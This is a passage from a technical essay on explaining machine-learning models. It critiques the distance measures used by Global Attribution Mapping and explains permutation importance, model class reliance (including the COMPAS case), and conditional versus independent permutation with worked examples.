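To support the claim that GAM's distance is a metric, Ibrahim and colleagues cite Lee and Yu's *Mixtures of weighted distance-based models for ranking data*. In Lee and Yu's model, rankings scatter around a central ranking, and the whole group shares one set of weights attached to positions in that central ranking. Weights fixed in this way would make the claim true. In *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, Piek and Petrov (2024) prove that the weighted Kendall distance is a metric when every pair of items has a fixed positive weight. If two rankings disagree about the order of a pair, any third ranking must disagree with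 exactly one of them, so the distance through the third ranking also includes that pair's weight. The proof does not apply to GAM because the weight there depends on which two explanations are being compared. Reversing the same two features adds 0.0225 to the direct distance but only 0.0081 to the distance through the third explanation.

The literature on ranking doesn't support the claim about Spearman. In slides for a talk, Lee and Yu describe even the unweighted rho squared as "A distance but not a metric". With three items, the distance from ABC to BAC is 2 and the distance from BAC to BCA is 2, but the distance from ABC to BCA is 6, which violates the triangle inequality. Qian and Yu (2019), in *Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data Using the R Package rankdist*, list the properties that Lee and Yu's weighted distances keep, and the triangle inequality is not among them.

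### What this does to the groups

K-medoids does not need a metric. It assigns each case to its nearest medoid by comparing distances, and it chooses new medoids by adding distances up. Neither step can raise the total distance, so the algorithm still converges. Without a metric, however, two cases close to the same medoid are not guaranteed to be reasonably close to each other.

The damage comes from multiplying the shares. A disagreement counts only to the extent that both explanations give weight to the features involved. Suppose GAM has to assign a case with shares of (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) to one of two medoids:

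| Medoid | Kendall distance | Spearman distance | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | 0.0576 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| (0.02, 0.03, 0.95) | 0.0006 | 0.12 | 1.86 |

The first medoid is almost identical to the case, while the second ranks the features in exactly the reverse order and puts 95% of the weight on a feature that hardly matters to the case. GAM assigns the case to the second medoid under both of its formulas.

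The problem is worse for sparse explanations. If two explanations have no feature in common, every product is zero, so the distance is zero. The Kendall formula also gives zero when they share only one feature, because a penalty requires two shared features. In the SP-LIME example, cases A, B and C are all at distance zero from one another under both formulas, although C depends only on a feature that A and B do not use. LIME explanations of text are usually this sparse, because each includes only a few words out of thousands. These faults should matter less when all the explanations spread their weight over mostly the same features, as gradient methods often do on tabular data with a modest number of features.

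Zero distances also make the reported shares less reliable. When all members of a cluster rank the features in the same order, every member is an equally good medoid. With two features, the program may report (0.99, 0.01) or (0.51, 0.49) for the same cluster, depending on which member it examines first. The silhouette score does not reflect this problem. If half of the cases have shares of (0.51, 0.49) and the other half (0.49, 0.51), the score for two clusters is a perfect 1, although the model relies on the features almost equally in every case. Ibrahim and colleagues' first test used two features, so it could show that GAM separates cases by their leading feature but could not reveal the fault in the weights.

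A simple fix is to use the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in the last column of the table. It is a metric, and K-medoids can use it unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately replaced it with rank distances because they thought that treating attributions as plain vectors would ignore information about rank, but the Manhattan distance does respond to reversals in rank. If one explanation puts feature $i$ ahead of feature $j$ by a margin $g$, and the other puts $j$ ahead by $h$, the distance between them is at least $g + h$. A reversal between near-ties therefore adds much less than one between features separated by wide margins.

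Another candidate is the weighted Kendall distance that Qian and Yu use in their own software. It gives a swap of neighbours a fixed weight at each position, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of swaps that turns one into the other. A swap of the top two features can then add more to the distance than a swap at the bottom. This distance is a metric on rankings, but it ignores the shares, so reversing a near-tie would give the same distance as reversing (0.9, 0.1).

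### What a subpopulation is

Even with a better distance, a GAM subpopulation would be a set of cases with similar explanations. The members need not share any trait, and the model need not follow a different rule for them. Suppose a model predicts a restaurant bill by adding the prices of the food and drinks. For a table that spent £90 on food and £10 on drinks, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives weights of 90 and 10, so the shares are (0.9, 0.1). A table that spent £10 on food and £90 on drinks gets (0.1, 0.9). GAM sorts the tables into two subpopulations, one in which food is important and one in which drinks are, although the model and the restaurant both calculate every bill with the same sum. A different baseline could divide the same tables differently.

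GAM can also group together people for whom a feature has opposite effects on the prediction. Suppose a drug raises the predicted chance of recovery by 0.3 for some patients and lowers it by 0.3 for others, and age has a weight of 0.1 for everyone. After the first step, every patient has shares of 0.75 for the drug and 0.25 for age, so GAM returns a single subpopulation in which the drug is important. If the model is right about these patients, the group contains both people whom the drug helps and people whom it harms, which is the difference a doctor would most want to know about.

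Clusters of explanations may not correspond to different kinds of people. *Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) and neural networks*, an introduction by Ibrahim, Louie and Modarres on Capital One's website, gives the example of a flu model for which headache and fatigue matter in one subpopulation and fever and sneezing in another. It suggests that doctors could study the groups to understand "how humans respond differently to the flu". The clusters might reflect such a difference, but they might also appear because one clinic measures temperatures carefully and another rarely does, so the model has learned to rely on fever only where the record is informative. The attributions could be the same in both situations. To tell them apart, a doctor would need evidence about the patients and the clinics, which GAM does not use.

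A cluster's list of members is still a useful starting point. An analyst can use it to compare the ages, clinics or error rates of two clusters, which the explanations don't include. If the explanations for a cluster containing 15% of loan applicants give postcode a high weight, the bank knows how many decisions to review and which ones.

### Compared with SP-LIME and later approaches

GAM and SP-LIME summarise the same kind of table for different purposes. SP-LIME favours variety, so its selection can include a feature that matters in only a few cases. GAM minimises total distance, which favours common patterns. It may use an extra medoid to split a large, varied cluster before it gives ten unusual cases their own. Someone looking for rare faults therefore has more reason to start with SP-LIME, while someone who wants to know how widespread a pattern is needs GAM's group sizes. SP-LIME also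 shows the signs of the weights. GAM users can recover them by keeping the original attributions and looking up each cluster's members.

In the newsgroup example, GAM is the method designed to estimate how many classifications rely on "Posting". But if each explanation has only a few words, most of GAM's distances would be zero, so the Manhattan distance would be the safer choice.

*ExplainReduce* also provides group sizes, but it groups cases together if one local model predicts the black-box output for all of them. In the restaurant example, a single linear model predicts every bill exactly, so one explanation would cover all the customers. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say a model works the same way for a group. GAM's advantage is that it needs only a list of weights.

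Regional effect methods divide the inputs instead of the explanations. They look for rules, such as "age over 60", that separate cases where a feature changes the output in different ways. An extra pound spent on food adds a pound to every bill, so there would be no reason to divide the restaurant's customers. These methods could divide the patients by the trait that reverses the drug's predicted effect, and the doctor could read that trait from the rule. But if the reversal depends on a gene that nobody recorded, the model cannot represent the reversal, and no grouping of its inputs or explanations will reveal the two kinds of patient.

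## How permutation importance is computed and tested

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's loss when one feature's values are shuffled. It needs no attributions and, unlike SP-LIME and GAM, uses the true outcomes. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data, so Breiman could test each tree on the rest. He shuffled one feature among a tree's left-out cases, recorded the loss of accuracy and combined the results from all the trees. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) shuffled the inputs of the whole model instead of each tree's inputs, which works for any model, including a neural network.

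### Shuffling one column

For a trained network, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on cases with known outcomes and compute the average loss.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same network on the altered cases, compute the new average loss and subtract the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.
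5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

Testing 30 features with 10 shuffles each takes 301 runs of the network over the data, including one without shuffling, and no retraining. If one feature occupies several columns, such as a yes/no column for each blood group, the analyst should shuffle those columns together, because shuffling them separately would give some patients two blood groups and others none.

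Suppose that, instead of a network, a small formula predicts how many cones an ice cream stall will sell in a day: 50, plus 10 for each degree Celsius, plus 60 at the weekend. The table shows four days and one shuffle of their temperatures.

| Temperature | Weekend | Cones sold | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled temperature | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
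| 20 | No | 240 | 250 | 100 | 24 | 290 | 2,500 |
| 24 | No | 300 | 290 | 100 | 28 | 330 | 900 |
| 22 | Yes | 350 | 330 | 400 | 20 | 310 | 1,600 |
| 28 | Yes | 370 | 390 | 400 | 22 | 330 | 1,600 |

The average squared error rises from 250 to 1,650, so this shuffle gives temperature an importance of 1,400. Two other shuffles, (22, 20, 28, 24) and (28, 22, 24, 20), give average errors of 1,350 and 3,150. Together, the three shuffles pair each day once with every other day's temperature. The average error over all these mismatched pairs is 2,050, so the importance is 2,050 − 250 = 1,800.

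These calculations estimate a quantity that Fisher and colleagues define for the whole population. Let $X'_j$ be the value of feature $j$ in a second case, drawn independently of the first. The ordinary loss and the loss after the switch are

$$e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j}))\bigr], \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X'_j, X_{-j}))\bigr].$$

Averaging over all $n(n-1)$ mismatched pairs gives an unbiased estimate of $e_{\text{switch}}$, but requires 999,000 model runs for 1,000 cases. Splitting the data in half and swapping the feature's values between the halves is also unbiased and takes only one run per case. Ordinary random shuffles leave an average of one case with its own value, so on average they underestimate the importance by a fraction $1/n$. This bias is 25% for four days but only 0.1% for 1,000.

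### What the score equals in a linear model

Suppose an analyst fits the linear model $f(x) = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_k$ by least squares. Its errors $e = Y - f(X)$ then average zero and have no correlation with any feature. Replacing $X_j$ by $X'_j$ changes the error to $e + b_j(X_j - X'_j)$, and the average squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2b_j\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e\,(X_j - X'_j)\bigr] + b_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j - X'_j)^2\bigr].$$

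The middle term is zero, because $e$ is uncorrelated with $X_j$ and $X'_j$ comes from an unrelated case. The squared difference between two independent draws of a feature averages twice its variance. Hence

$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = 2\,b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

Fisher and colleagues prove a more general formula for any linear model, which reduces to this one for a least-squares fit.

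Suppose the ice cream formula is the least-squares fit to a long record of days, with an average squared error of 800. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, its variance is 16 and its importance is $2 \times 10^2 \times 16 = 3{,}200$. Two days in seven are weekend days, so the weekend feature has a variance of 0.204 and an importance of about 1,470. Recording the temperature in Fahrenheit would change the coefficient and the variance but not the importance. The score depends on the population as well as the model. In a summer with a standard deviation of only 2 degrees, the importance of temperature would fall to 800 and the weekend would rank first, although each extra degree would still add 10 cones to the prediction.

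Because of the factor of two, the score overstates how much the loss would rise if the model did without the feature. Replacing each day's temperature with the average would raise the loss by $b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j) = 1{,}600$. Shuffling raises it by twice as much because the shuffled temperatures also vary, in ways unrelated to the day being predicted.

Permutation importance can also take the form of a ratio, which Fisher and colleagues call model reliance:

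$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} .$$

For temperature the ratio is $4{,}000/800 = 5$, and for the weekend it is 2.8. A value of 1 means shuffling makes no difference. A value below 1 means shuffling improves the predictions, which can happen if the model treats a feature as raising the outcome when it lowers it. The difference and the ratio always rank the features in the same order within one model, but they can disagree across models. If the stall owner added a feature that halved the baseline loss to 400 without changing the temperature coefficient, the difference would still be 3,200, but the ratio would rise from 5 to 9.

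Permutation importance also depends on the choice of loss. If shuffling a feature lowers a binary classifier's predicted probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.60 in every case, the classifier still picks the correct class every time. The feature's importance is therefore zero when measured by accuracy, even though shuffling it changes the predicted probabilities and any importance score based on them.

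### Training data or held-out data

Breiman tested each tree on cases it had not learned from, and the linear formula shows why this matters. Suppose the stall owner adds a column of random numbers and fits the model to 50 days. By chance, the column will get a nonzero coefficient, and its importance on the training data will be twice the squared coefficient times the column's variance. This can't be negative, and it averages about $2 \times 800/50 = 32$. On new days, the real column is as unrelated to sales as a shuffled one, so its importance averages zero.

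A score of 32 is small compared with 3,200, but a flexible network can fit noise much more closely than a straight line can. A score on the training data is still useful for showing what the network used to fit that data, including the noise.

Fisher and colleagues argue that held-out data are not strictly necessary. They derive an upper bound on the error in estimated reliance that holds for every model in a class, and the bound shrinks as the data grow, provided the class is not too complex. Large networks form a very complex class, so the result has limited practical use for them. Fisher and colleagues describe the confidence intervals from this kind of theory as impractically wide.

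Repeating the shuffle averages out the randomness of the shuffle itself, but not the randomness in which cases are in the test set or which network the training produced. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*. They compare six models of patients' survival, including two neural networks, on five medical datasets. They divide each dataset into parts, use each part in turn as the test set, and give every model identical shuffles, so differences between models do not come from different permutations. They report how results vary across the test sets, but warn that the training sets overlap and the resulting intervals are only a rough guide.

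### A score and a significance test

Permutation importance estimates how much a model's loss rises when a feature's values are shuffled. A significance test estimates how likely a score at least that large would be if a null hypothesis were true. The test can also use shuffling, and the null hypothesis it tests depends on how the data are shuffled.

The simplest test keeps the network fixed. An analyst shuffles one feature in the test data 99 times and compares the original loss with the 99 new ones. If the original is lower than all of them, the p-value is $1/100$. The null hypothesis is that the feature is independent of the outcome and the other features taken together, because the real arrangement of the column is as likely as any shuffled one only under that condition. The test may therefore reject because the feature is related to the other features, even if it carries no information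 about the outcome.

In 2010 Altmann and colleagues proposed shuffling the outcome column instead, training a new model on the shuffled data, computing every feature's importance, and repeating this many times. A feature's p-value is the share of its importances from the shuffled data that are at least as large as its importance in the real data. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is unrelated to all the features. Shuffling the outcome preserves the correlations between features and the number of categories in each, so the test can correct for a method that scores some kinds of features higher even when nothing predicts the outcome. The test takes a lot of computation for a neural network, because 100 repetitions require training 100 more networks.

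A small p-value in this test is evidence that some feature matters, but not necessarily the one being tested. A useless feature that is correlated with a useful one may score high on the real data and low once the outcomes are shuffled. Neither test checks whether a feature adds anything once the others are known. Checking that requires shuffles that preserve the feature's relation to the other features.

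A feature's importance can also be statistically significant but very small. If each degree added only 0.1 cones to sales, the importance of temperature would be 0.32 against a baseline loss of 800, a model reliance of 1.0004. With enough days of data, a test would still detect it.

### Many good models of one problem

Suppose the stall records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, as in the example adapted from Raskutti and colleagues. After the Fahrenheit readings are converted to Celsius, the following models make identical predictions for every real day.

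| Coefficient on Celsius reading | Coefficient on converted Fahrenheit reading | Importance of Celsius | Importance of Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 800 | 800 |
| 20 | −10 | 12,800 | 3,200 |

Each score is correct for its own model, but none is the importance of the Celsius reading for predicting sales. Scores can also differ between models without such duplicates if an analyst accepts small differences in accuracy. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. He suggested combining many good models into one. Fisher and colleagues object that many good combinations may also exist, each relying on different features.

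Their own approach reports the whole range. They choose a class of models, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model $f$ in the class that predicts nearly as well as the reference, which means that

$$e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon .$$

Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. If the upper end is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of predictive accuracy. A high lower end means that every good model in the class relies on it.

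Suppose the stall has only a Celsius thermometer and weekends are no warmer than weekdays. The class contains all linear models, the reference is the least-squares fit, and the tolerance is 80, which is 10% of the reference model's loss of 800. Moving the temperature coefficient from 10 to $b$ raises the loss by $16(b-10)^2$, so coefficients from about 7.8 to 12.2 are within the tolerance. Model reliance ranges from 3.8 to 5.4, so all of these models depend heavily on temperature. With both thermometers, a model can ignore the Celsius reading or give it an arbitrarily large coefficient without losing accuracy. The range for Celsius then starts at no reliance and has no upper limit, unless the class restricts the size of the coefficients.

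The range covers only models in the chosen class. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues generated outcomes from a curved function of two features and used only linear models to estimate how much the true function relied on each. With up to moderate curvature, their 95% intervals contained the true reliance at the intended rate. With stronger curvature, they missed it too often because no good linear model relied on the features to the same degree as the true function. Larger samples generally made this worse, since the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from retraining a model on resampled data, began to fail at moderate curvature. Fisher and colleagues' intervals were typically two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

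### Race, sex and the COMPAS score

US courts increasingly use commercial tools such as COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that makes COMPAS keeps the program private, so outsiders cannot shuffle its inputs. Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to estimate indirectly how much the score depends on race and sex.

The analysis used records and COMPAS scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The outcome was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended. Flexible models were trained to predict a defendant's score from similarity to 500 reference defendants, and their reliance on features was measured on the other 2,873. The Rashomon set included models with a loss up to about 10% above that of a reference model. Race and sex were shuffled together as one group, and age, the number of prior offences and whether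 the current charge was a felony as another.

| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range | Loss after retraining without them, divided by loss with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 | 0.94 |
| Age, priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 | 1.87 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%, and some good models do not use them at all. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in the COMPAS score, and matter less than the other group. The last column is consistent with this conclusion, since a model retrained without race and sex predicted the score slightly better on held-out defendants.

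The conclusion assumes that some good model in the class relies on race and sex, or on unrecorded stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. Nobody can check this without access to the program. The upper limit of 3.61 for the other group comes from a restriction on the models, not from the data, so COMPAS may rely on those features more than the range suggests. A low importance score for race also does not show that race has little influence on who gets a high COMPAS score, because unequal arrest rates can make the number of prior offences a proxy for race, and the analysis includes that number in the other group.

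### What is possible for neural networks

Finding the ends of the range means searching the whole model class for the good models that rely on a feature most and least. Fisher and colleagues give efficient methods for linear models and for the similarity-based models of the COMPAS analysis, but leave the computation for neural networks open. This problem still seems largely unsolved. Donnelly and colleagues (2023) proposed estimating the whole distribution of importance over a Rashomon set. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have estimated such distributions over entire model classes only for simple models.

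An analyst can find a lower limit on the width of the range by training 20 networks from different starting weights, since every good network has a reliance inside it. If their scores differ widely, no single network's score can represent the problem. Similar scores don't prove that the range is narrow, because the same training procedure may keep finding similar networks while very different ones fit equally well.

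An analyst with 20 networks can average their feature importance scores, or average their predictions and compute the scores from the combined model. The results can differ because a loss such as squared error is not linear in the predictions. Paillard and colleagues favour averaging the predictions, and the gain is clearest for leave one covariate out (LOCO), which trains a second model without the feature and subtracts the full model's loss from the second model's. LOCO's error is mainly the difference between the two models' excess risks, where excess risk is the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest possible one. Averaging predictions lowers the excess risks because the models' individual mistakes partly cancel, whereas averaging scores leaves them unchanged.

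Paillard and colleagues state that combining the predictions of $B$ models with correlation $\rho$ multiplies the main part of the LOCO error by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$. With 10 models and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.55. The formula looks too optimistic as a general rule, because averaging reduces only the part of the excess risk that comes from variation between models. In taking the difference between the full and reduced models, the proof also drops their systematic errors, which is justified only if those errors are equal.

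The experiments support combining the predictions for LOCO. On three artificial problems with 20 features, the combined model gave more accurate importances and separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably. On a breast cancer dataset with 10 known driver genes and 40 scrambled ones, it ranked more of the driver genes near the top. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten tree-based models combined explained 62% of the variation, compared with an average of 54% individually. The combined model also gave clearer importance to two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, although there is no complete list of relevant proteins to check the results against.

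For permutation importance the benefit almost disappeared. On the same three artificial problems, with 512 cases and 100 repetitions, the combined models predicted much better, but their permutation scores were barely more accurate. A short calculation shows why when the features are independent of one another and the loss is squared error. Shuffled inputs then have the same distribution as real ones, so the average of $f^2$ is the same before and after the shuffle. Expanding the squares leaves

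$$e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y f(X_j, X_{-j})\bigr] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y f(X'_j, X_{-j})\bigr].$$

This expression is linear in $f$, so the average of the models' scores equals the score of their average. Integrated gradients are also linear in the model, so averaging the models' attributions always gives the attributions of the averaged model.

Paillard and colleagues' result on permutation importance assumes that every combination of feature values within the data's range can occur, but it does not require the features to be independent. In their test problems, features were either independent or had a correlation of only 0.3. The two thermometers violate the assumption, and for them it matters a great deal whether importance is computed before or after averaging the models. If one model uses only the Celsius reading and another only the Fahrenheit reading,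 the average importance of Celsius across the two is 1,600. In the model that averages their predictions, its importance is 800, although all three models predict the same sales every day.

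## Correlated features and the choice between independent and conditional permutation

When the ice cream stall's owner shuffles the Celsius readings, a day whose Fahrenheit reading converts to 12 °C may get a Celsius reading of 30. No real day has that pair of readings, so the training data contains no example of what the network should return. Shuffling one of two strongly correlated features forces the model to extrapolate, which means running it on combinations of feature values unlike any in its training data. The importance score then partly reflects how the model happens to behave on those combinations.

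Two thermometers are an extreme case, but weaker correlations have the same effect. Suppose two features follow normal distributions with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. In the original data, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 and exceeds 1.34 in about one case in 370. Shuffling one feature raises the gap's standard deviation to 1.41, so the gap exceeds 1.34 in about one case in three.

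Some of the new inputs are impossible, not just rare. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes sex produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

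### Simulations with a known formula

To see how much this matters, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data from a formula with ten features:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0\,X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon .$$

Every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for the first two, whose correlation the experimenters can set. All ten features have the same spread, so the sizes of their coefficients give the correct ranking of their importance.

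In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the paper, Hooker and Mentch (2019) ran this test on 50 datasets of 2,000 cases each. They trained a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. When all the features were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger one. The error therefore required both correlated features and a model flexible enough to depart from the formula where there were no data.

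More data helped only partly. In a variant of the test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8 and tried samples of 100 to 5,000 cases. In small samples, even modest correlation made the pair look more important than features with a coefficient of 1. Larger samples removed this effect when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5. The correct average is 4, because the pair ties with $X_8$ for ranks three to five.

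A forest's error is easier to see with a simpler formula, $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $X_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. Suppose both features are 0.1 in some case, and shuffling raises $X_2$ to 0.9. The right prediction is still 0.1, but hardly any training cases lie near (0.1, 0.9). Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in one rectangular region, so the region containing this point must extend to cases where both features are low, giving a prediction near 0.1, or to cases where both are high, giving one near 0.9. If half the trees do each, the forest predicts about 0.5, and $X_2$ appears to matter. One hundred neural networks trained on data from this formula made a different kind of error. Their predictions varied much more from network to network where one feature was high and the other low than near the training data, and such erratic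 predictions also raise the importance score of $X_2$.

Correlation does not always inflate a network's scores. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with networks that explained about 99% of the variation in new data. At a correlation of 0.9, the networks' scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ stayed close to their values for independent features, and only the forest's scores rose.

The error can do harm when analysts use the scores to choose features. If they repeatedly discard the lowest-scoring feature, they may keep several correlated features that add little to one another and drop a stronger predictor. Hooker and Mentch also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data. Nobody knows the right ranking for these data, so the example shows only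 that the choice of method can determine which features analysts keep.

### The case for independent sampling

In the example with $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, the forest's output changes with $X_2$ in the empty corners. A positive score for $X_2$ therefore correctly reflects the forest's behaviour but not the formula that produced the data. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the formula. They distinguish this aim from a "model audit", which summarises a trained model as it stands, and accept that the best summary of a fixed model depends on the application.

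Janzing and colleagues defend independent sampling for explaining a program's output. Their example uses Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the difference between one output and the average output. The calculation adds features one at a time, and each feature's share is the change in the expected output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

The calculation needs values for the features that have not yet been added. Conditional sampling draws them from cases that match the features already added, while independent sampling draws them from the whole population. Suppose the program is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$.

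| Features already in | Expected output, conditional sampling | Expected output, independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Under conditional sampling, $x_2$ changes the expected output by $x_1 - 1/2$ if it enters first, because it reveals the value of $x_1$, and by zero if it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, $x_1/2 - 1/4$. When both features are 1, $x_2$ gets a credit of 1/4, the same as $x_1$, although the program does not use it. Under independent sampling, $x_2$ gets zero and $x_1$ gets the full $x_1 - 1/2$.

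Janzing and colleagues prefer independent sampling for the same reason they use the $do$ notation for program inputs. Typing in a value for one input leaves the other inputs free to vary as they usually do, which breaks their link to the input that was set. Independent sampling does the same. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, called for conditional sampling in theory and used independent sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right method, so better estimates of the conditional version would make SHAP worse.

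Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, ask that features carrying the same information, such as a height in inches and in centimetres, receive consistent attributions, even when the model uses only one of them. In Janzing and colleagues' example, only the conditional values treat the two copies alike. No method can give the copies equal credit, give the unused one zero and still account for the output.

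The argument about Shapley values does not carry over unchanged to permutation importance. Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value with one drawn from its distribution given the other features. A feature that the program ignores scores zero, because changing it never changes the output. But a feature that the program uses can also score zero. Since $x_2$ determines $x_1$, a conditional draw of $x_1$ always returns the original value, so $x_1$ scores zero even though it is the only feature the program uses. If the outcome equals $x_1$ and the loss is squared error, independent permutation gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of zero.

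### The case against impossible inputs

Critics of independent permutation reply that a model's behaviour on inputs that never occur is of no interest. Borgonovo and colleagues give an example from the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records with 13 features. They trained a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. For one house with a recorded value of 8.8, the model predicted 6.0, a reasonable error. Yet SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate, because the calculation mixed this house's features with those of other houses. For one of the resulting inputs, the model predicted a value of about −1,000.

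The figure of 448 describes the program, but only on inputs that no real house would produce. Whether such inputs matter depends on what the user needs to know. If the stall's Celsius thermometer breaks and the Fahrenheit one keeps working, the network will receive mismatched readings, and independent permutation gives a rough idea of how much worse its predictions will be. Fisher and colleagues say importance scores can help identify features that need precise measurement and scenarios in which a model may fail. Independent permutation also suits an auditor who needs to know whether a program uses an applicant's sex. If another column duplicates that information, the conditional score could be zero even if the program uses the applicant's sex.

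A conditional score is more useful for learning what information supports the model's accuracy on ordinary cases. Conditional and independent scores can both be correct, as even specialists who favour conditioning concede. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls a high score for a merely correlated feature "not outright wrong", but warns that it may surprise users accustomed to regression coefficients.

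### Three scores for one feature

In the linear model from the previous section, extrapolation adds no error, because a correctly fitted line stays correct where there are no data. Any difference between independent and conditional permutation therefore arises because they measure different quantities. Let the model have two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, and let the coefficient of $X_1$ be 1. The best linear prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $0.9X_2$, which leaves a residual variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

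Independent permutation replaces $X_1$ with a value from an unrelated case, so the loss rises by twice the variance of $X_1$, or 2. Conditional permutation keeps the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ predicts and replaces only the remainder, so the loss rises by $2 \times 0.19 = 0.38$. If the analyst drops $X_1$ and refits the model, the coefficient on $X_2$ rises by 0.9 to make up for the missing feature. The new model misses only the remainder, and the loss rises by 0.19. The conditional score is twice as large because conditional permutation replaces the remainder with fresh noise, while the refitted model leaves it out.

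| Procedure | Rise in loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent permutation | 2 | How much worse would this model predict if its value for $X_1$ came from an unrelated case? |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | How much worse would it predict with another value of $X_1$ that is plausible given $X_2$? |
| Drop and refit | 0.19 | How much accuracy would a new model lose if nobody collected $X_1$? |

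All three scores are exact, and each calculation starts with the same model. An analyst deciding whether to pay for a second thermometer needs the third score. The first score would overstate the thermometer's value by a factor of ten.

Low conditional scores can mislead too. Suppose $X_2$ also has a coefficient of 1. Each feature then has a conditional score of 0.38 and a drop-and-refit score of 0.19, so both may look dispensable. But dropping both raises the loss by the variance of their sum, $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$, which is 20 times the increase from dropping either one. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing or permuting correlated features together and then retraining, a check that one-feature scores cannot replace.

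### Shuffling among similar cases

The simplest way to permute conditionally is to swap values only between cases whose other features are similar. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, use the forest itself to decide which cases count as similar:

1. For each tree, take the features correlated with the one under test and note the values at which the tree splits them.
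2. Use those values to divide the tree's left-out cases into groups.
3. Shuffle the tested feature within each group, leaving everything else in place.
4. Compute the loss of accuracy and average it over the trees.

The groups must be narrow for this to work. In the linear example, splitting the cases into halves by $X_2$ lowers the score from 2 to 0.97 if the features are normal. Splitting them into quarters lowers it to 0.61, still well above the exact value of 0.38. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. Dividing each of five correlated features into quarters makes 1,024 groups, so with 1,000 cases, many groups would have too few to swap.

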